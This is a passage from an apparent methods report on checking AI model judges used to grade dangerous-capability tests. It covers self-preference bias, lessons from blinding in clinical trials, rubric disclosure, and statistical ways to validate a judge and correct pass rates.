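GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is probably a ratio of two small error rates, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. GPT-5 also writes good code, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was about 14 for the two hardest groups, 7 for the next, and 0 for the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, but much of it remains unexplained.

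Some results show no clear self-preference. On the instructions, only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On the medical replies, both Llama judges were harder on themselves than on others, and neither Claude judge had a ratio above 1. HealthBench has no answer key for these replies, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as the reference. That panel includes the judges' own families, so this method probably understates self-preference.

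On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored its own medical replies about 4 points higher than its usual leniency would predict. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own 1.5 points higher even though its ratio was below 1, so whether a judge counts as biased depends partly on whether bias is measured in points or as a ratio. Wang and colleagues found little self-preference on their computer-defence reports, but their method understates it.

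Self-preference differs from developer bias and can work against the developer's commercial interest. A judge that overlooks failures by models in its own family makes them look more dangerous on a dangerous-capability test, but would make them look safer on a test of defensive skill.

The argument's fourth premise also doesn't fully apply to self-preference. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on the instructions but didn't eliminate it. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced it. Disagreement between judges from different companies can therefore reveal a judge that favours its own model, but not a slanted rubric that every judge reads in the same way.

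### What clinical trials show about graders who know too much

Medical researchers have long asked whether people grade differently when they have hopes or expectations, and blinding has been standard in medicine since about 1950. A blinded assessor doesn't know which treatment a patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

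Each trial gives an odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure under the new treatment with the odds under the control. The researchers divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors were more favourable to the new treatment. The average was 0.64 (95% range 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower on average, which exaggerated the treatment's benefit.

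In the median trial, the two sets of assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the difference. Most of their disagreements cancelled out, and the few that didn't caused the bias. In the ordering example, changing three of 100 transcripts from pass to fail would reduce the number of passes from 52 to 49.

Other reviews find a smaller effect or none. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded with unblinded trials in 46 meta-analyses of outcomes that required an assessor's judgement. The average ratio was 1.01, with a range of 0.86 to 1.18. They say blinding may matter less than many people believe, but that other differences between the trials may have hidden its effect. Comparing two assessors within the same trial largely avoids that problem.

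Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of both kinds. The comparisons within trials gave a ratio of 0.86 for unblinded assessors (range 0.81 to 0.92). Pitre and colleagues rate this evidence as moderately certain and call the overall effect of blinding modest. An exaggeration of 14% is probably a safer estimate than 36%.

The type of outcome matters too. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, another review, reports no average effect when objective and subjective outcomes are pooled, but exaggerated results for subjective outcomes alone. Its result for yes/no outcomes comes from the 2012 study, so it isn't independent support. If the same holds for AI tests, a grader's hopes should influence answers to "Is this plan feasible?" more than answers to "Did the page return an order number?"

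*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that unblinded assessment of subjective outcomes can bias results by an unpredictable amount and in an unpredictable direction. One of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied was probably biased against the new treatment. It compared an oral drug with an intravenous version of the same drug.

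This evidence supports the third premise only by analogy. Trial assessors usually apply criteria that someone else has written, while a developer may also choose the criteria, which gives it more room to bias the result. But a model judge has no preference for the company's success unless someone writes one into its instructions. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found no significant link between the size of the bias and how involved the assessors were in the trial, which they used as a proxy for personal preference. With 21 trials, the test was weak, and it leaves open whether bias requires a stake in the result or only an expectation about it.

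There is evidence that grading choices can change scores, but none of the AI studies above measured how much developers' interests actually do. Pombal and colleagues measured how models treat their own answers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the judge without asking what a company with a stake in the result would choose. A direct measurement would give the same transcripts to a developer's staff and to outsiders, have both groups write rubrics and grade borderline cases, and show the scores to only half of each group as they worked.

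### What happens when outsiders use the rubric

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) did test whether people who had not built a rubric would apply it as its developers did. Its benchmark concerns ordinary advice, and human graders produced the main scores. The paper studies "goal displacement", in which a chatbot comforts the user but leaves out the practical help the user asked for. For instance, someone who has lost a job and asks what to do first might get reassurance but no advice to apply for unemployment benefits.

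In the rubric's "deletion test", the grader mentally removes every sentence that only offers support and decides whether a complete reply remains. If almost nothing remains, the reply gets 3, the highest severity score. A reply that is still complete gets 0 or 1. The two authors used the rubric to score 4,134 responses from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each one.

Ariel and Laban admit that two people who develop a rubric together will agree "almost by construction", so they recruited two outside raters, who scored 191 of the responses. The table gives weighted kappa for the severity of displacement and for how far the reply advanced the user's goal. The model judges were GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.

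| Comparison | Responses | Severity | User's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author with author | 191 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Outside rater with outside rater | 191 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Outside raters with authors | 191 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Outside raters with model judges | 191 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Model judge with model judge | 4,134 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The outsiders agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the authors weren't relying on private knowledge or reading borderline replies in their own way. The gap between people and model judges was larger than the gap between outsiders and authors.

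The outside scores changed some of the benchmark's results slightly. On the 96 responses to questions designed to provoke displacement, replacing the authors' scores with the outsiders' raised the rate for the leading models from 4.2% to 8.3% and left large open-weight models at 33.3%. It lowered the rate for small models from 42.9% to 33.3% and for mid-tier models from 46.7% to 40.0%. The order stayed the same, except that large open-weight and small models tied. Judging by the percentages, no group's count changed by more than two responses, but a change of two could decide whether a model passes a safety test with a fixed threshold.

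Outside raters who use the developers' rubric, as they did here, can reveal a biased reading of it but not a biased choice of criteria. Someone who thinks reassurance is itself useful to a frightened person, for example, would reject the deletion test. Ariel and Laban say they score replies against the goal the user stated, without deciding what every user would prefer. That choice is sensible, but it affects the scores, and outside raters who apply the rubric faithfully will reproduce that effect.

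### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to take part in grading. They know how to get the best performance out of their own model, and they see its answers first. Pencharz and colleagues found that rubric problems tend to appear when new models write more detailed answers, so someone has to read those answers and revise the rubric. If an impartial outsider set a bad criterion in advance and nobody could change it, the score would still be wrong.

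Another reason to limit outside review is that a detailed rubric for a dangerous task can amount to instructions for doing it, so each additional reader adds some risk. Outside review also takes time. STREAM notes that teams often run and review these tests under intense pressure from commercial schedules, which makes a long external review hard to fit in but also makes mistakes more likely.

Developers don't always favour the convenient result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, although a looser reading of its tests would have been easier. This counts against assuming that every developer wants a low score, but one cautious decision doesn't show that the grading behind other decisions was neutral.

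These are reasons for developers to help write and apply rubrics, but not for keeping the versions they tried from everyone else. An outside reviewer with clearance can read a hazardous rubric in private, and keeping a log of changes takes little time.

### Remedies and the choices they leave open

Hiding the model's identity helps when people grade borderline answers from several models, but it helps less when there is only one new model, because the graders know whose answers they are. Model judges may also recognise writing from their own model family without being given a name. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlates with a judge's ability to identify its own output.

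**Fixing the rubric in advance** is the most direct remedy for the selection in the ordering example. The developer would also have to fix the judge, the worked examples and the pass line before seeing the new model's scores, but it could still refine all four on answers from older models. If the new model's answers revealed a bad criterion, the developer could correct it and report the score before and after the change. This remedy would not correct a rubric that was slanted from the start.

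Outside authors can deal with developer bias in the rubric because they choose the criteria themselves. But they may be biased too, since a developer may be paying them or they may have built a reputation on finding dangers. A mixed group of authors is probably better than a single outside firm. STREAM notes that several companies' safety policies stress external scrutiny, but that by 2025 this had often meant publishing a report when they released a model. Such a report lets outsiders read the result but gives them no part in the grading.

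**Reporting several rubrics together** would replace the single 49 in the ordering example with a range of 41 to 57, so readers could see that the test doesn't show which side of the line the model is on. With model judges, grading the same transcripts five times costs far less than running the agent again. But a developer could also pick five strict rubrics, so an outsider should write at least some of them.

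**Disclosure** doesn't limit the developer's choices, but it lets others see some of them. STREAM has 28 reporting items, and a report gets 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each. Nine of the items cover how the developer built and graded the test.

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Test size | How many items the model answered, and how the developer selected them if it used only part of the test |
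| Format and scoring | What form answers took, how the test scored them, and any departure from its designers' advice |
| Grading criteria | Who wrote the answer key or rubric, and how anyone checked it |
| Human graders | Their qualifications, affiliations, number and recruitment |
| Human grading process | The instructions, whether graders were blinded, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | How well the graders agreed, with a statistic |
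| Judge model | Which model graded the answers, and any changes made to it |
| Automated grading process | The rubric and instructions, a sample prompt, and how the developer combined repeated grades |
| Validation of the judge | Whether the developer compared it with experts or another judge, and how well they agreed |

The three items on human graders apply only when people do the grading, and the last three apply only when a model does. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Another item covers which score ranges would indicate a dangerous capability and whether the developer set them before or after the test.

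STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly biased test can still get full marks. A developer that never validated its judge can get full credit for the validation item by briefly explaining why. None of the nine grading items covers how many versions of the rubric the developer tried, or what the model scored under each. In the ordering example, the developer could report this in one line: "We tried two rules. The model passed 52 times under the first and 49 under the second."

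## How can a model judge be checked before its scores are used?

STREAM asks developers whether they compared their judge with experts, but it doesn't explain how to make the comparison. Expert time is the main resource needed, so the evaluator has to decide which transcripts the experts should read and know what can be concluded from their grades.

### The procedure in the DNA-ordering case

Suppose an agent has attempted the ordering task 1,000 times, 20 times on each of 50 versions that differ in the harmless part and the supplier's page. The evaluator can check the judge in seven steps.

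1. Write down the decision and the costlier error. Here the developer will add safeguards if at least 15% of attempts succeed. A success that the judge fails makes the model look safer than it is, while a failure that it passes costs mainly time and money. The evaluator therefore treats misses as the costlier error and sets 5% as the highest acceptable miss rate before seeing any grades.
2. Have two experts grade a sample independently, criterion by criterion, without seeing the judge's scores. The sample must include attempts that the judge failed. The experts then settle their differences from the log, but the evaluator keeps the original grades because they show how far two experts agree.
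3. Settle the rubric on one part of the sample and test the judge on another. The evaluator uses ten versions of the task to decide, for example, whether a ready-made part counts, then freezes the rubric and the judge's instructions. The other 40 versions, with 800 attempts, are for the test. Splitting by version keeps near-identical transcripts from landing in both parts.
4. Take worked examples only from the first part. If a test transcript or a near copy appears in the prompt with its score, the judge can simply repeat that score.
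5. Grade an empty transcript and a perfect one, as Lin did with exam answer sheets. The right scores are 0 and 6. An agent that did nothing has overlooked no error message and spent no money, so a literal-minded judge may award it criterion 4 and part of criterion 5. That would be a fault in the rubric. A useful third control is a perfect order that stops at a saved draft and ends with a false claim of success.
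6. Compare the judge with the experts separately on successes and on failures.
7. Repeat the test after any change of judge, instructions or rubric. An evaluator who tries many prompts on the same test transcripts and keeps the best one has in effect tuned the judge on them, so some transcripts should be new each time.

### Successes and failures need separate figures

Suppose the judge passes 160 of the 800 test attempts and fails the other 640. To save time, the experts read a random half of the passes and a random tenth of the fails. They confirm 45 of the 80 passes and find one real success among the 64 fails.

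The judge caught an estimated 90% of the successes in the full set. It caught 45 of the 46 in the sample, or 98%, but each sampled attempt that it passed stands for two attempts in the full set, and each that it failed stands for ten. The full set therefore contains an estimated 90 successes that the judge caught and ten that it missed. By the same arithmetic, it was right on an estimated 630 of 700 failures, which is also 90%. Statisticians call the share of successes that a judge passes its sensitivity, and the share of failures that it fails its specificity.

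Overall accuracy is 90% too, but a judge that failed every attempt would reach 87.5%.

Drawing the transcripts at random matters as much as the weighting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, warns that error rates from a convenient validation set can be wrong for the full material if the harder cases are mostly outside that set. An evaluator who gives the experts only short, tidy transcripts will probably overrate the judge.

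### What a sample size buys

The estimate of ten missed successes comes from a single transcript. If the experts had found two successes among the 64 fails, the estimate would have been 20, and the judge's estimated sensitivity would have fallen to 82%. The evaluator needs many known successes to measure the miss rate properly.

Suppose the judge passes all 60 known successes. A judge that misses 5% of successes would do this with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The evaluator can therefore barely rule out a miss rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence.

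| Known successes | Misses found | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The first row is realistic. The UK institute's experts usually grade 50 answers. If a tenth of those are successes, the judge is tested on only five, and grading all five correctly is very weak evidence of how many successes it would miss.

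When successes are rare, the evaluator can have a person create some by placing correct orders on the mock-up page in different ways, including ordering the ready-made part from the catalogue. These transcripts will probably contain fewer wrong turns than an agent's, so a judge may find them easier to grade. The table also assumes that the successes are independent, and 60 orders for the same part on the same page provide much less information than 60 independent successes.

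### Correcting a pass rate for judge error

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra gives the true pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge passed 20% of the attempts and correctly graded 90% of successes and 90% of failures, so the corrected success rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%, or 100 successes in 800 attempts. The judge passed 90 of those successes and 70 of the 700 failures, for a total of 160, which is the observed 20%. The correction moves the rate from above the developer's 15% threshold to below it.

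An uncorrected success rate is too high when successes are rare and too low when they are common. For this judge, the error changes direction at a true success rate of 50%, so on a hard task the uncorrected rate will usually overstate what the system can do, even though the judge also misses some successes.

The corrected rate has its own margin of error, because the judge's error rates are only estimates. If those estimates came from 50 known successes and 50 known failures, with 45 of each judged correctly, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from 0% to 21%. With 200 known failures instead of 50, it would run from 6% to 18%. Both intervals include 15%, so the developer still couldn't decide from either. Quadrupling the known successes instead of the failures would hardly narrow the original interval, because most attempts are failures and small errors in specificity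 affect nearly all of them. An evaluator who wants a precise pass rate therefore needs expert grades on failures, while one who worries that the judge misses successes needs them on successes. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each before dividing up the rest of the budget.

The correction is much less stable when successes are rare. Suppose the judge had passed only 11% of the attempts. At a specificity of 90%, it would pass 10% of attempts by an agent that never succeeded, so the corrected rate is 1.25%. If the true specificity were 92%, the corrected rate would be 3.7%, and if it were 88%, the formula would give a negative number, which an evaluator would report as zero. Fifty known failures are too few to tell which of these specificities is right.

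A poor judge also makes the correction unstable. If the judge grades only 60% of successes and 60% of failures correctly, the formula's denominator falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so any error in the observed rate is multiplied by 5 instead of 1.25.

A judge that finds no successes may be missing all of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check agents handling transactions, points out that an observed success rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless there are independent human grades. When a judge passes none of 100 attempts, the true rate is probably below 3.3% if the judge catches 90% of successes, but it could be almost 15% if the judge catches only 20%.

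### Error rates may not carry over to a new system

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new transcripts as on the ones that experts graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. None of the graded pairs came from two human-written reviews, so the study had to assume that the rates also held for such pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

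In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on exam questions with known answers and found that it sometimes failed badly. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
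|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges graded Gemma 3's answers much less accurately than the other model's. One of the judges, Mistral Large, comes from a different company, so favouritism within the Gemma family can't fully explain the gap. Using one model's error rates to correct the other model's score produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was better.

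A safer method, PPI++, starts with the experts' pass rate on a sample of the new model's transcripts. It then adjusts that rate by some fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the transcripts and its pass rate on that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ gave reasonably accurate margins of error even with weak judges. It requires new expert grades for every model, which is another reason to repeat the check when the tested system changes, not only when the judge does.

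### The alternative annotator test

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires a known correct grade for each transcript. When experts disagree and nobody can say who is right, an evaluator can instead check whether the judge would be an acceptable substitute for one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a statistical test for this, which needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 items.

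Suppose three biologists and the judge grade the same 100 orders:

1. Set the first biologist aside. For each transcript, see whether her grade or the judge's agrees better with the other two biologists.
2. Work out how often the judge does at least as well as she does, and how often she does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the judge's share is no higher than hers minus an allowance, epsilon. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
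4. Repeat the test for the other two biologists, and correct for having run three tests.
5. Count how many of the three null hypotheses the tests reject. The judge passes if the share is at least half, which with three biologists means two.

If the judge agrees better on eight transcripts, the biologist on 14, and they tie on 78, their shares are 86% and 92%, counting ties for both, a gap of six points. The judge clearly beats the threshold with an epsilon of 0.2, the value that Calderon and colleagues recommend for expert graders, but the result isn't significant with an epsilon of 0.1. In real data, the models failed on nearly every dataset when epsilon was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3, so an evaluator should fix epsilon before grading starts. The recommended 0.2 seems generous for a test in which a miss is the more serious error.

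Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten ordinary datasets. Without worked examples, all six passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on comparisons of chatbot answers. On images of skin lesions, the models they tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape, which is a good reason to test each criterion separately.

If a judge passes the test, using it in place of one more grader from the same pool is justified for the same kind of material. Passing doesn't show that the judge's grades are correct, because the test compares them with the other graders' opinions. Weak graders also make the test easier to pass, so the evaluator has to report who the graders were and how well they agreed with each other.

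The basic version of the test can pass a useless judge when successes are rare. If all three biologists find the same four successes in 100 transcripts, a judge that marks every transcript as a failure ties with each of them 96 times and loses four times. It trails each biologist by only four percentage points, so it passes against all three. Calderon and colleagues describe the same flaw and offer a version that gives rare labels more weight. In this example, the judge's share would fall to 50% against each biologist's 100%, and the judge would fail. A dangerous-capability evaluation should always use the weighted version.

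When there is only one expert, as with RAND's DNA-ordering transcripts, another version tests whether the judge or less qualified people agree more closely with the expert. An evaluator can also make the judge look good in this version by recruiting poor graders.

The original test compares the judge with each grader individually, so it doesn't suit projects where many experts each grade a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that does. It draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that disagreement in the group rises by no more than about 10%. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human graders and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

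Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and the dataset mattered more than the model. They advise against using the test if agreement between people is below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, and acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with the human graders.

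### Autorubric

Evaluators can do some of this with the free software presented in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The software sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call and requires a short reason for every verdict. It takes worked examples only from a separate training set and balances them between "met" and "not met", so the judge doesn't infer that one verdict is more common. It can also combine several judges, and calculates kappa for each criterion.

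The judge may also answer that it can't assess a criterion. The evaluator can choose to leave that criterion out of the score, but in the ordering case, an agent could then get full marks even though nobody knew whether it had placed the order. If the criterion is essential, it would be better to send the transcript to an expert.

The software's tests used ordinary material. On 819 held-out verdicts about students' chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five. Adding the examples made 54 verdicts match the human graders that hadn't before, but 32 others stopped matching. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on the task reached 86.8%. On reports by three research agents, two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.53). Both ranked the agents in the same order, but the gap between the top two was significant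 with only one judge.

In a third test, on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for response length 81% of the time but identified only 14% of the replies labelled too long. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that no combination of settings was best for every judge. The software makes a check easier to run, but the evaluator still has to supply the expert grades.

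### Screening judges without expert labels

If experts are scarce, an evaluator can first weed out unsuitable judges without them. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, published a six-stage method in October 2026 and tried it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students:

1. Decide what to measure, and leave anything that code can check to code.
2. Look for missing, impossible, duplicated or constant scores.
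3. Compare each local judge with two commercial ones, and keep it if its agreement with them is not detectably lower than their agreement with each other.
4. Test whether judges favour their own model family or the source of the training data.
5. See whether the choice between the tested systems depends on the judge.
6. Have experts grade independently, without seeing the judges' scores, and keep a judge if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

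Five judges scored two small coaching models on seven measures. Two of the three local judges passed stage 3 on six of the seven measures, and no judge met the criterion for bias. The checks also found that some of one model's replies had been cut off, and that one commercial judge gave warnings of invented facts that no other judge supported. Stage 2 needs few resources, would suit any evaluation, and might have exposed RAND's faulty optimised prompts.

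Stage 3 is a weaker check than it appears, because a small sample makes differences harder to detect and so makes a judge more likely to pass. The stage also favors judges that agree with the two commercial models, including on any mistakes those two share, and could reject a judge that is more accurate than either.

DeShong and colleagues haven't carried out stage 6, and a language model wrote all their training and reference data without expert review. Their results show that the screening can be carried out, but not that it picks accurate judges. It is best used to shorten the list of candidate judges before experts start grading.

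### When people should make the final decision

Human grades should decide the result when the judge's margin of error includes the decision threshold, as it did in the ordering case. The experts can do this without reading all 800 transcripts. Reading all 160 passes would let them remove the false ones, leaving about 90 real successes, or 11%. For the true rate to reach 15%, the 640 fails would have to contain another 30 successes. If the experts read a random 100 of those fails and found no more than one success, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 15%. If the judge had missed ten successes, a sample of 100 would contain one or two on average, so the experts might find more than one and have to read further.

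People should also decide the grade when the judge refuses to grade a transcript, when a new system uses a method that wasn't in the test sample, or when there are too few known successes to measure the miss rate. In these cases, the earlier check gives no reason to trust the judge on the transcripts that matter most.

If two biologists reading the same log often disagree about whether the agent placed an order, the evaluator should reexamine the rubric before comparing any model judge's scores with theirs.
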